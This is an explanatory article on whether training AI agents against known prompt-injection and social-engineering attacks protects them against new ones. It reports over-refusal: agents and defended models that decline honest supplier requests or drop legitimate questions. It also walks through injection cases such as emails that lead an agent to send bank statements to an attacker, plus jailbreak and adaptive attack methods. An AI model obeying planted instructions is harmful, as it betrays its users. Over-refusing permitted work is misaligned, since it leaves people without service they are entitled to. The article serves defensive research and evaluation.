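# Does training AI agents on known attacks protect them against new social-engineering attacks?

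## What it means for resistance to carry over to new attacks

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools such as email, a web browser or a payment service to send messages, book flights or pay invoices. To do this, it has to read what other people write, and some of those people are fraudsters. Developers respond by training models on examples of manipulation, and a model can become very good at resisting those examples. But fraudsters change their stories, so much of the value of the training depends on how far the resistance carries over to attacks that weren't in the training data.

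### How an agent comes to read a stranger's text

The model inside an agent only reads and writes text. A surrounding program gives it the developer's instructions and the user's request. When the model writes a command such as "open the latest email", the program carries it out and adds the result to the same text, and the model continues from there. After many commands, one sequence contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and text from many outsiders.

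OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives two everyday examples. In the first, a user asks an agent to research apartments, and one listing contains text meant to make the agent recommend that listing regardless of the user's criteria. In the second, a user asks an agent to answer overnight emails, and one email leads the agent to find the user's bank statements and send them to the attacker.

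A language model has no built-in way to separate text by who wrote it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Engineers fixed that by passing the visitor's text to the database in a form that cannot run as a command. Language models have no equivalent because they only predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens so far. Developers can label outside content as data and train a model to put instructions above anything in the data that looks like an instruction, but David C regards both as attempts to add a distinction that the technology itself does not make.

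### Planted instructions and false trust

In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content an agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a tool's output, to make the agent act against its user's wishes. In social engineering, which predates AI agents, an attacker uses false identity, trust, authority, urgency or emotion to manipulate a target into doing something harmful.

The two differ in how much an agent can decide by checking where a piece of text came from. An agent shouldn't forward bank statements because a recipe page tells it to, whatever reasons are given. Developers can turn that into a general rule. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command that gives each instruction an authority level. Instructions come from OpenAI, developers and users, and the author of a recipe page is none of these. An agent that applied such a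 rule without error would ignore every planted command.

No rule of that kind is enough to stop a scam. An agent that handles a company's invoices has to act on what suppliers write, and suppliers do sometimes change banks. A fraudulent request can match an honest one word for word, so the agent can't tell from the text alone who sent it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds and hears from customers all day, some of whom are lying. In *SEA*, a benchmark of simulated fraud by He, Han and colleagues (2026), the attacker by definition can only talk to the agent through outside message channels and cannot change the developer's instructions or plant anything in tool outputs, so any loss comes from the agent's own decision under pressure.

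Sources differ on how prompt injection relates to social engineering. OpenAI's 2025 explainer calls prompt injection a type of social engineering. *AutoPI* (2026), which automates attacks on agents to test them, instead treats social engineering as one of five classes of injection technique. In its classification, social engineering targets the model's reason to comply, while other classes target features such as the text's apparent source or legibility. Both usages fit real cases, since a planted instruction can also claim an employer's authority or invoke a deadline. OpenAI reports that the most effective real injections increasingly use such tactics.

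### What training on attacks does

A common training method uses three pieces of text per example. For the invoice agent, a developer writes an attacked input, which contains the user's instruction to process the mail and an email in which a supposed supplier asks the company to send future payments to a new account. The developer also writes a desired response, in which the agent leaves the payment details unchanged and alerts the user, and an undesired response, in which it changes them. Training software computes how probable each response is under the current model, then slightly adjusts the model's numerical weights to make the desired response more probable relative to the undesired one. It repeats this over many examples.

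Preference optimisation trains a model to prefer the correct response to the one the attacker wanted. *LocalAlign* (2026) describes Meta-SecAlign, a leading trained defence against prompt injection, as working this way. Developers can train on a fixed set of attacks, or they can search for new attacks against the model while it trains, which is adversarial training in the strict sense.

The training update favours certain outputs without specifying a rule, and many different rules would produce those outputs on the training examples. The agent might have learned that certain phrases are suspicious, that bank details must never change, or that it should confirm a supplier's identity before acting. Someone who looked only at its behaviour in training could not tell which. OpenAI says its models fall short of their specification partly because a model can produce the right outputs in training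 for unintended reasons, then behave in unintended ways when the situation changes.

### Four levels of novelty

The situation can change a little or a lot, and four levels of change are enough to sort most of the evidence. Suppose training has taught the invoice agent to refuse the supplier's emailed request.

**Level 1, repeated.** The same email arrives again. Refusing it takes memory and little else.

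**Level 2, reworded.** The email comes from a different supplier, with another amount, account number and phrasing. The specific text an attacker uses is called the payload, and rotating it means changing such details while keeping the same trick. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents in a simulated shop, does this mechanically by making eight further copies of each of 40 handwritten tasks, with new identities, contact details and order numbers. Rotation takes an attacker almost no effort. Because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack, David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases.

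**Level 3, new technique.** The goal is still a change of bank details, but the email now says that a colleague in accounts has already approved it and only the data entry remains. A technique is the way an attack persuades or misleads, whatever its wording or goal. The training example contained no claim about the procedures of the agent's own side. The simulated customers used by Hashemi Rad and colleagues try a closely similar tactic, claiming that a previous agent gave approval.

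**Level 4, new setting.** Over a long chat, someone posing as a person the user knows builds trust and eventually asks for a password, never mentioning bank details. Both the goal and the channel are new. In one task by He and colleagues, the supposed relative starts with small expenses in a family emergency and asks for login credentials only at the seventh of eight steps.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of injections mostly found on live websites, labels every attack by its method of persuasion, goal, position on the page and wording. These labels make the levels more precise. Level 2 changes the wording and details, level 3 changes the method of persuasion but keeps the same goal, and level 4 changes the goal and position, and usually the method of persuasion too.

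The boundary of level 3 is still unclear. *AutoPI* counts authority claims and social proof as separate techniques within social engineering. Researchers test for carry-over with held-out attacks, which they keep out of training. If they hold out only social proof, the agent has still trained on similar techniques such as authority claims. If they hold out the whole attack family, meaning all the attacks that share a technique or a form, the agent has seen nothing similar. Both experiments test "unseen" attacks, but the second is a much harder test.

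The table shows some rules that the agent might have learned from the same training. The rules are invented, but each fits the original example.

| Rule the agent has absorbed | 1. Same email | 2. Reworded | 3. Claimed approval | 4. Password in a chat | Honest change of bank details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse emails with these phrases | resists | fails | fails | fails | completes |
| Refuse changes that nobody has approved | resists | resists | fails | fails | completes if the email mentions approval |
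| Refuse every change of bank details | resists | resists | resists | fails | refuses |
| Confirm through a separate channel before giving out money or secrets | resists | resists | resists | resists | completes after checking |

Even the last rule has limits. In He and colleagues' hardest difficulty setting, accomplices answer the agent's calls and messages and confirm the false story.

### Measuring resistance

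The basic measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal. How to interpret an ASR depends heavily on how hard the attacker tried. A static attack is fixed in advance, regardless of the model being tested. An adaptive attacker watches how the defended model responds, revises the attack and tries again.

Chen and colleagues tested seven agents against static and adaptive attacks on the same 1,024 tasks. They first showed the agents the injections as found, then let an automated attacker revise each one, for up to 64 attempts in all. As found, the injections succeeded on between 0.49% and 4% of tasks. After revision, they succeeded on between 30.66% and 95.41%. The ranking of the agents also changed. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 looked about equally safe against the static attacks, at 0.49% and 0.59%, but the adaptive attacker succeeded against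 GPT-5.5 on 65.23% of tasks and against Kimi K2 on 95.41%. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than either against the static attacks, at 2.05%, but best against the adaptive ones. So a static score can be a poor guide even to which of two agents is safer.

Part of that rise comes simply from having more tries, which is why researchers also report ASR@k. It counts a case as lost if any of *k* attempts works. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, then

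ASR@64 = 1 − (1 − 0.02)^64 ≈ 73%.

If attacks instead always succeeded in 2% of cases and never in the rest, ASR@64 would stay at 2%. The single-attempt success rate therefore does not determine ASR@64. An attacker who learns from failures can also exceed the estimate that assumes independent attempts. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports the complement of ASR@*k*, which is the share of scenarios that withstand all of the first *k* adaptive attempts.

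Adaptive tests come closer to what a determined attacker would do, but they make it hard to tell how new an attack must be to succeed. The attacker may start with a new wording and then switch to a new technique, and the final attack success rate (ASR) doesn't show which change made the attack succeed. With held-out static attacks, researchers can identify which kind of change defeats the defense, but only among the attacks they thought to include. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) uses both, with six adaptive attacks and five held-out static families.

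These numbers mean little unless we also know how the agent treats honest people. Suppose two agents each receive 100 fraudulent and 100 honest requests to change a supplier's bank details. Agent A refuses all 200. Agent B phones each supplier on the number already on file. It falls for 10 of the frauds, completes 95 of the honest changes and refuses the other 5. Agent A does better on ASR alone, with 0% against Agent B's 10%, but because it refuses every request, the company would be equally protected with Agent A switched off.

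Two further measures catch this. Benign utility is the share of legitimate tasks an agent completes when there is no attack. Over-refusal is declining legitimate requests because they resemble attacks, and Agent A does it every time. The two are not mirror images, since an agent can also fail an honest task through plain incompetence. Hashemi Rad and colleagues fold safety and usefulness into one score by pairing each attack with related honest requests:

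PST = (1/|S|) Σ r_s · c_s

Here S is the set of attacks, r_s is 1 if the agent explicitly refused attack *s* and handled the case safely, and c_s is the share of the matched honest requests it completed. PST stands for paired selective trustworthiness. Agent A scores 0. Agent B scores about 0.86 if its mistakes are spread evenly over the cases.

Real agents can come close to Agent A. He and colleagues added five safety rules to GPT-5.4's prompt, and its ASR on their Chinese-language tasks fell to 0.6%. But the same agent refused 55% of honest requests, even though a check had confirmed they were genuine. In *Multimodal-SEA* (2026), attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 7.1% of the time, and its over-refusal rate was 32.1%.

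Training can also make an agent worse at its ordinary tasks, though not in every setting. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares Meta-SecAlign with the undefended model on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in everyday office tasks. On the Slack tasks, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 23.81% to 2.86%, but benign utility also fell, from 52.38% to 28.57%. On the banking tasks, ASR fell from 27.08% to 1.39% and benign utility stayed at 25%.

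Over-refusal is a particular problem when measuring carry-over, because the two can look the same. An agent that refuses every change of bank details passes every attack test up to level 3, and a researcher who tested only attacks would conclude that it had learned to recognise a new technique. To check, the researcher can send the agent a legitimate version of the level 3 email, in which a colleague really has approved the change and the agent can confirm it. With that check in place, researchers can test at which level any trained defence stops working, and what raises or lowers that level.

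## Experiments that withhold whole attack families from training

Withholding whole attack families from training is the most direct way to test whether training protects agents against new kinds of attack. If an agent trained only on planted commands also resists false claims of approval, it may have learned something that applies to both.

A model may also resist the withheld attacks just because it has had more training. Extra practice at an ordinary task can make a model harder to mislead even when the practice contains no attacks. A leave-out experiment therefore needs a control, a second model that gets the same amount of extra training without the attacks. Khan and P (2026) ran an experiment with such a control at Intel, described in *Antares-Smaug*.

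### Four families in training, nine held out

The target was Laya, an open-weight decision model with 421 million parameters. Laya reads a text, a question and a list of named options, and returns a probability for each option. A company could use it to sort support tickets, with software acting on the top option without human review. Laya writes no text and uses no tools, so an attacker can at most push it towards a wrong option.

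The test set had 566 items with three, five or twelve options each. Khan and P wrote 81 attack conditions, each a fixed edit that a program applied to every item. Of these, 18 belonged to four families that the defender could use, 49 belonged to nine held-out families, and the remaining 14 separated the ingredients of an attack.

The four open families were commands to choose a particular option, the option's name inserted in the text like a ready-made label, character noise such as typos and look-alike letters, and neutral filler such as a notice about a mailing address. Three of the held-out families also used sentences in the text: newly worded commands, imitations of chat markup and model replies, and false claims that a reviewer or customer had confirmed the answer. The other six were edits to an option's description, decoy options, unfamiliar Unicode tricks with invisible or unusual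 characters, commands with disguised spelling, large amounts of text about the target option, and new filler.

Khan and P counted only items that the model answered correctly without an attack. A sentence attack succeeded if the model chose the option the attacker wanted. A character or filler attack succeeded if the model gave any wrong answer.

Every model in the training experiment started from the public version of Laya and trained on the same 2,818 base rows plus 761 extra rows. The extra rows were plain copies of existing rows for the control, and the same rows with attacks added for the defended models. Four defended models each trained on one open attack family, and a fifth trained on all four. The control also trained on some attacks, because 109 of the base rows contained a written injection.

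Training on all four families cut the success rate of held-out sentence attacks from 33% to 3%, but it cut the combined rate for Unicode tricks and new filler only from 25% to 20%. The table gives the change for each model in percentage points. The control's rates differ by about a point between comparisons because each comparison uses only the items that both models answer correctly.

| Held-out attacks | Control's ASR | Trained on commands | Trained on planted labels | Trained on character noise | Trained on neutral filler | Trained on all four |
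|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence attacks | 34.3% | −30.0 | −29.1 | −4.5 | −15.8 | −30.0 |
| Disguised commands and floods about the option | 16.5% | −9.6 | −11.1 | −2.0 | −6.5 | −8.6 |
| Unicode tricks | 34.7% | −2.2 | −1.0 | −3.7 | −1.8 | −3.0 |
| New filler | 17.0% | +0.4 | +0.3 | +6.2 | −7.7 | −7.4 |

Laya has to pick an option, so over-refusal can't explain the gains. Training could still have hurt accuracy on unattacked items. The model trained on all four attack families scored 1.9 points lower on those items than the control, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

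Khan and P trained each defended model only once. When they trained a similar model twice with different random seeds, the two runs' scores differed by an average of 1.1 points per family. A 30-point drop is far larger than that difference, but the 3-point drop on Unicode tricks is much weaker evidence.

### What carried over

Khan and P found that a model trained only on commands resisted planted labels almost as well as commands, with cuts of 17.9 points for labels and 22.1 for commands. Against held-out sentence attacks, it did as well as the model trained on all four families. These results contradicted their written prediction, made before the experiments, that training on one family would help against that family and little else.

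Khan and P's explanation is that resistance carried over to any attack with the same surface form, a sentence in the text that names an option. Their tests of separate ingredients, run on an undefended model trained on the base rows alone, support this. The strongest command from the open families moved that model to the attacker's option on 37.1% of items, compared with 2.0% for a command that named no option.

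This makes the held-out sentence attacks less new than they look. A person would see a false claim that a reviewer has confirmed the answer as a different trick from a blunt command, and it would count as a new technique on the four levels of novelty. But both put the option's name into the text, so for Laya the change may be closer to rewording. How new an attack is depends partly on what the model responds to, not only on how the experimenter grouped the attacks into families.

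Training rows with neutral filler added no commands and promoted no option, yet they cut held-out sentence attacks by 15.8 points, more than half the gain from training on real commands. Khan and P don't give a cause. One plausible explanation is that each row kept its correct answer while filler sat before or after the message, so training rewarded the model for ignoring irrelevant text. Most injected sentences, like some of the filler, sit at the end of the message. If this explanation is right, some of the resistance has little to do with recognising attacks.

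For an agent, that would help against planted instructions, which are usually unrelated to the user's task, but much less against fraud, where the deceptive email is part of the task.

Resistance to character attacks failed to improve for a different reason. Even training on character noise improved results on that family by only 5.8 points, so there was little resistance to carry over. The damage from these edits closely tracked the number of extra tokens they produced (a rank correlation of 0.96 on the undefended model). Text that looks normal to a person can reach the model as a long string of fragments. The table's filler row is simpler to explain, because only the two models trained on filler improved on new filler.

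### A filter written from the same attacks

Khan and P also wrote a rule-based filter based only on attacks from the four open families. It removes zero-width spaces, converts some look-alike letters and deletes sentences that match a list of suspicious phrases. They recorded a cryptographic fingerprint of its code before producing any held-out result, which shows that they did not adjust it afterwards.

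On the undefended model, the filter cut the two open families of sentence attacks by 72%, from 22.9% to 6.5%. It cut held-out sentence attacks by only 27%, from 36.8% to 27.0%. David C warned of this weakness in such filters. Training on the same four families had cut the held-out sentence attacks by about 90%.

The filter did better than training against Unicode tricks, though, reducing them from 34.9% to 23.7%. Its character rules repair some of the text before Laya reads it, whereas training leaves the damaged text in place.

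A second filter cut the success rate of Unicode tricks to 1.5% and of held-out sentence attacks to 15.5%. Khan and P wrote that filter knowing which families were held out, and they don't count it as a held-out test. The contrast is a reason for caution about leave-out experiments, including theirs. They wrote all thirteen families themselves, mostly with five or fewer templates each, and language models wrote the test items and their correct answers. Attacks written by someone else and tested on real tickets could have quite different success rates.

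### Thirty-four tries instead of one

All these success rates are averages over fixed attack strings. An attacker who sees the model's output can try several strings on the same item and keep whichever works. Khan and P approximated this attacker by picking the best of 34 held-out strings for each item.

Against the model trained on all four families, a single string succeeded on about 5% of items on average. If every try had an independent 5% chance, the share of items lost after 34 tries would be

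1 − (1 − 0.05)^34 ≈ 82%.

The observed figure was 58%.

| Strings tried per item | Independent tries at 5% | Model trained on all four families | Undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.3% | 23.2% |
| 5 | 23% | 15.0% | 53.9% |
| 10 | 40% | 26.2% | 65.3% |
| 34 | 82% | 57.9% | 87.0% |

The shortfall means that if one string succeeds on an item, another is more likely than average to succeed on it too. Differences in strength between the strings can't explain the shortfall, because with independent tries, a mix of strong and weak strings averaging a 5% success rate would succeed on more than 82% of items.

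Even so, the average greatly understates the risk from an attacker who can try all 34 strings. An average success rate of 5.3% means that about 1.8 of the 34 strings worked per item, or about three for each of the 58% of items where the attacker succeeded, and the attacker needs only one. Compared with the undefended model, training cut the average success rate by 77% but cut the share of items where this attacker succeeded by only 33%. The filter did far worse on this test, as the attacker still succeeded on 84.2% of items with the filter, against 87.0% without it.

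Which figure matters depends on whether the attacker can keep trying the same company. Someone who sends one email to each of a thousand companies succeeds at roughly the average rate, while someone who can repeatedly try one company gets closer to the higher figure, unless a failed attempt alerts the company. Khan and P's attacker has the advantage of always finding the best string in a fixed list, but unlike an adaptive attacker, it never writes new ones.

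### Training on one kind of jailbreak

Laya is a small classifier, so its results may not hold for models that write and act. Some evidence on models that write comes from studies of jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get a model to produce harmful content. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained a language model against one attack method and then tested it against many others.

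The training attack was GCG, an automated search that changes a string of tokens step by step to make a harmful answer more probable. Mazeika and colleagues kept a pool of 180 such attacks. In each round they updated eight of them against the current model, then adjusted the model to make the harmful answers less likely and a fixed refusal more likely. They also trained on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. They called the method R2D2 and compared the resulting model with Zephyr 7B, which had the same starting point and much the same fine-tuning but no training on GCG.

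| Attack | How it works | ASR on Zephyr 7B | ASR after R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (used in training) | searches for an effective string of tokens | 69.4% | 6.3% |
| Human jailbreaks | reuses templates that people wrote | 66.5% | 13.7% |
| Stochastic Few-Shot | has a language model write attacks from earlier examples | 63.7% | 43.1% |
| PAP | rephrases the request using persuasion techniques | 32.4% | 24.8% |
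| PAIR | has a language model rewrite the request after each reply | 59.1% | 47.8% |
| TAP | explores several branches of such rewrites | 67.8% | 61.9% |

R2D2 lowered the success of every attack, but the reduction ranged from 91% for GCG to 9% for TAP. Mazeika and colleagues say the improvement was smaller for methods unlike GCG, such as PAIR, TAP and Stochastic Few-Shot. They suggest that training may need to include several diverse attacks. *AutoPI* cites the study for a stronger claim, that adversarial training protects least against attacks unlike the one used in training.

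That claim fits the bottom of the table better than the top. Handwritten jailbreaks look nothing like GCG's strings of tokens, yet their success fell by 79%. PAIR and TAP revise their attacks against the model, but that can't be the whole explanation, because GCG does too. PAIR, TAP and PAP all use readable prose written to make a particular request seem acceptable. The result is discouraging for social engineering because PAP is the closest of these attacks to a fraudster's persuasion, and its success fell by less than a quarter. But the models are from early 2024 and the experiment didn't measure how alike the attacks are, so it supports a loose rule at best.

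Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that most jailbreaks reuse a common set of skills, and that combinations of known skills can reconstruct attacks that look new. On that view, withholding an attack family from training is a hard test only if the family needs a skill that the training attacks lack.

### Detectors tested on a missing attack type

Several experiments from 2026 withheld whole attack families from the training of detectors, which label a prompt as malicious or harmless before the main model acts on it. A detector doesn't have to carry out a task, so these results are better evidence about recognising attacks than about behaving well under them.

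In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) trained a detector on a dataset of 5,441 synthetic prompts and withheld three attack types: obfuscation (encoded or disguised text), payload splitting (a command broken into parts) and attacks in other languages. The detector was 100% accurate on a random sample of familiar types and 75.5% accurate on the held-out test set, where labelling every prompt malicious would have been 66.0% accurate.

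The detector caught every test attack of the two familiar types, although their wording and surrounding documents were new. It caught 88.1% of split commands but only 18.2% of obfuscated ones. The foreign-language sample had just eight attacks, too few to show much. In terms of the four levels, rewording did not reduce detection, but new techniques did, by amounts that varied widely. As with Laya, the hardest attacks were those that changed how the text itself reached the model.

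Akhi then added 24 examples of obfuscation and splitting to the training data. Accuracy on a test set of other attacks of these types and the harmless prompts rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. Neither more training data of the old kinds nor a larger model had a comparable effect. On a separate set of encoded prompts, both attacks and harmless ones, detection of attacks rose from 23.3% to 96.0%, but the share of harmless prompts that the detector correctly let through fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. The detector had learned to treat encoded text as an attack because the training data contained no harmless encoded text.

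Held-out attacks may also differ from the training attacks in ways unrelated to technique. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models, using 18 public collections of attacks and harmless prompts. Fomin measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random attack above a random harmless prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same collections, but fell to 0.912 when Fomin withheld each collection in turn.

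Fomin also withheld whole categories of attack. The classifier labelled 62.3% of indirect prompt injections correctly when one collection of them was withheld at a time, and 61.6% when all three were withheld, so training on other collections of injections barely helped it recognise a new one. For harmful requests, accuracy fell from 71.1% with one collection withheld at a time to 44.6% with both withheld, perhaps because the two collections closely resemble each other.

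Each collection's recognisable style probably contributes to the gap. A classifier using the same activations could tell which collection a prompt came from with 89.1% accuracy. Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts cause the whole gap, since removing 14 of those identified barely changed the result. They are still a reason for caution about the Laya result, because Khan and P's training and held-out attacks came from the same two people and modified the same kinds of synthetic text. The fall from 33% to 3% may be larger than it would be with other people's attacks.

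Two other studies report that protection carried over almost completely to unseen attacks. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests AdvGuard, which detects attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. When each of four attack families was withheld from training in turn, AdvGuard caught an average of 99.98% of the unseen attacks and raised no false alarms. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a jailbreak defence that adjusts selected attention heads, the parts of a model that control which earlier text it draws on. After training on plain harmful requests that used no jailbreak techniques, the defence rejected an average of 96.44% of attacks, compared with 96.58% after training on three kinds of attack. The over-refusal rate was about 10% in both cases.

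These results are compatible with the failures above if the defences learned to recognise the attacker's goal, because they could then detect attacks that use unfamiliar techniques. Every attack family in the AdvGuard test is a way to extract the hidden instructions, and every jailbreak contains a harmful request, however disguised. Fraud is much harder to detect this way, since an honest supplier can make the same request.

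## Models trained on fixed attack templates

StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign train the model itself to complete the user's task and ignore any instruction planted in an email or web page, whereas a detector only labels text. Sizhe Chen of UC Berkeley led all three projects. Each trains the model on a few simple attack templates, and for about a year the results suggested that this was enough to stop much stronger attacks.

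StruQ and SecAlign date from 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. Meta-SecAlign, the 2025 version, is still the baseline for newer trained defences.

### Separating instructions from data

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) tried to build what David C says language models lack, a way to pass in data that cannot run as a command. One of the system's two parts is a program in front of the model that puts the trusted instruction and the outside data into separate sections, divided by reserved tokens. The program also deletes any copies of those tokens from the data, so an attacker can't fake the start of a new instruction section.

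The second part is training on examples, which teach the model what the sections mean. Chen and colleagues started with an ordinary collection of instructions, accompanying data and good answers. They left half the examples unchanged to keep the model useful. In a quarter, they added the instruction from another random example to the end of the data. In the last quarter, they also put a fake answer before the added instruction, as if the first task were already finished. Examples with no data stayed as they were. The target was always the answer to the original instruction.

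The planted instructions were harmless tasks. They didn't need to be malicious, because the model was supposed to ignore any instruction in the data.

On two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama and Mistral, StruQ cut the success rate of every handwritten attack to 2% or less. It was less effective against TAP and GCG, two of the automated attacks in Mazeika and colleagues' study. StruQ's training included neither attack. On Llama, TAP's success rate fell from 97% to 9% and GCG's from 97% to 58%. On Mistral, TAP's fell from 100% to 36% and GCG's from 99% to 56%. Both models answered ordinary requests about as well as before.

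Resistance carried over, but unevenly. Chen and colleagues attributed this to pairing tasks at random in training, so that the planted instructions usually had nothing to do with the user's own. When TAP attacked the trained models, 68% of its injections were closely connected to the user's instruction.

### Training against the wrong answer

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, found another weakness in StruQ. Its training raised the probability of the right answer but did not directly lower the probability of the answer the attacker wanted. In a classifier with two labels, raising the probability of one label lowers that of the other. But a language model with a vocabulary of V tokens can write V^L different responses of length L, so the right answer can become more probable while the attacker's answer remains likely enough for the model to produce.

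SecAlign therefore gives the model both a desired and an undesired response. In one example from the paper, the instruction is to write a short program, and the data specifies that the program should check whether a number is prime. The developers plant an unrelated question in the data about whether dinosaurs exist. The desired response is the program, and the undesired response is an answer about dinosaurs. Both responses already exist in the original collection, so a script can build the training set by joining pieces of text. In about 90% of the attacked examples, the planted instruction directly follows the data, and in the other 10% a fake answer comes between them.

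The model then trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard form of preference optimisation. DPO adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

- x is the whole input, including the planted instruction.
- y_w is the desired response and y_l the undesired one.
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y. The θ stands for its adjustable weights.
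- π_ref is the same probability under a frozen copy of the model from before this training. Each ratio therefore measures how much training has changed the probability of a response.
- β controls how far the model has to move from the frozen copy before the loss becomes small. SecAlign uses 0.1.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose training leaves the desired response's probability unchanged and makes the undesired response e^20 times less probable. The expression in the outer brackets becomes 0.1 × 20 = 2, and the loss falls to about 0.13. In a response of 100 tokens, a factor of e^20 means making each token only 18% less probable.

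Nothing in the formula refers to attacks, so any cue that helps the model separate the two responses will lower the loss.

Meta-SecAlign keeps this loss but changes the training data, as Chen, Peng and colleagues explain in *SecPO* (2026). It puts untrusted text in a message role separate from the user's, and places the planted instruction at the beginning or end of that text with equal probability. The undefended model writes both training responses, one to the clean input and one to the planted instruction alone. The attacks still come from a static template. SecPO addresses this weakness by training on stronger attacks and changing the loss.

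### The original claim

Chen and colleagues tested SecAlign on five models, using three handwritten attacks and three automated attacks that search for an effective injection. The handwritten attacks never succeeded against it. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, the best automated attack succeeded 97% of the time with no defence, 45% after StruQ and 8% after SecAlign. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the figures were 89%, 27% and 1%. General answer quality did not fall on either model. Chen and colleagues conclude that the defence "generalizes well against unknown and yet-to-come attacks".

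The automated attacks gave better evidence than a low success rate on a list of old attacks, because they were run against each model after its defensive training, with full access to its weights. Their planted goal, making the model print one fixed word, was also absent from training.

But the tests covered a narrow range of strong attacks. They all had that same goal, and the automated methods mostly produced unreadable strings of tokens. The six attacks did not include TAP, which writes ordinary prose and had still succeeded in 36% of cases against StruQ on Mistral. The other automated methods may have had low success rates because the model had become hard to fool, or because these methods were poor at finding what would fool it.

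### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) provides evidence for the second explanation. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Three relied on prompts, three on training, four on separate filters and two on information hidden from the attacker. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero.

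The automated attacks mainly used two adaptive methods. In the reinforcement-learning method, an attacking model had 32 sessions of five rounds for each test case, and its weights changed as it learned what worked. In the search method, a language model proposed revisions for up to 800 queries per case. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

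Attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The three defences that rely on training did especially badly. Attacks developed with reinforcement learning succeeded against StruQ in every case tested and had a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers, which trains models to resist jailbreaks. Search-based attacks succeeded 96% of the time against Meta-SecAlign on AgentDojo's office tasks. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for static attacks on those tasks.

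Meta-SecAlign is Llama-3.3 70B with further training, so the undefended Llama is a useful comparison. The table's median covers only the cases where the search succeeded.

| Model | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR, up to 800 queries | Median queries to first success | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B, undefended | 35% | 100% | 14 | 56.7% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73.2% |
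| Meta-SecAlign 70B with the PIGuard filter | 0% | 64% | 93 | 38.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini, no added defence | 0% | 75% | 58 | 72.2% |

Training on templates cut static ASR to one-seventh and more than doubled the number of queries a successful search typically needed, without any loss of benign utility. But the search still eventually succeeded in nearly every case. Adding a filter helped more but reduced the agent's usefulness by almost half. GPT-5 Mini also resisted the search better than Meta-SecAlign, although the two models differ in too many ways to attribute this to any particular kind of training. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

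They compare the result with earlier work on image classifiers, where training on weak or precomputed attacks also produced resistance that adaptive attackers quickly overcame. Searching for new attacks during training did help, but only against the kinds of attack included in the search.

### Shortcuts that suppress harmless text

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested StruQ and SecAlign versions of Llama 3 and Mistral on harmless text, which should cause no trouble for models that have learned to recognise attempts to hijack a task. They looked for three shortcuts the models might have learned instead: reacting to the position of text in the prompt, to particular words, or to unfamiliar topics.

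For position, they put two unrelated multiple-choice questions in one prompt and asked for answers to both. They counted a refusal whenever they couldn't extract a valid answer, so the figures include empty and garbled replies. These are the refusal rates on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects:

| Model | Defence | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | none | 0.5% | 4.0% |
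| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | none | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The trained models answered the first question but not the second. This is unsurprising because the planted instruction always comes after the real data in StruQ and SecAlign's training data. A model could have answered every attacked training example correctly by ignoring the last instruction.

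The Llama figures need some caution because the second question was in a separate input section, which Meta-SecAlign reserves for untrusted data, so a trained model might have had a legitimate reason to ignore it. On Mistral, both questions were in the instruction section, and the effect was just as large. The undefended figures seem to come from questions asked one at a time, which makes them an imperfect baseline. But when Li and colleagues also tested Mistral with five questions per prompt, the undefended model's answer rate stayed steady across all five, while the StruQ version began to drop questions from the second one on.

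The evidence on trigger words is weaker. Li and colleagues took 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks and asked each model whether the prompt was an injection. On Llama, the false-alarm rate was 5.3 percentage points higher with StruQ than with no defense, and 8.9 points higher with SecAlign. On Mistral, it was 12.4 points higher with StruQ but 2.7 points lower with SecAlign. This was also an odd test for these models, which had been trained to carry out tasks, not to classify prompts.

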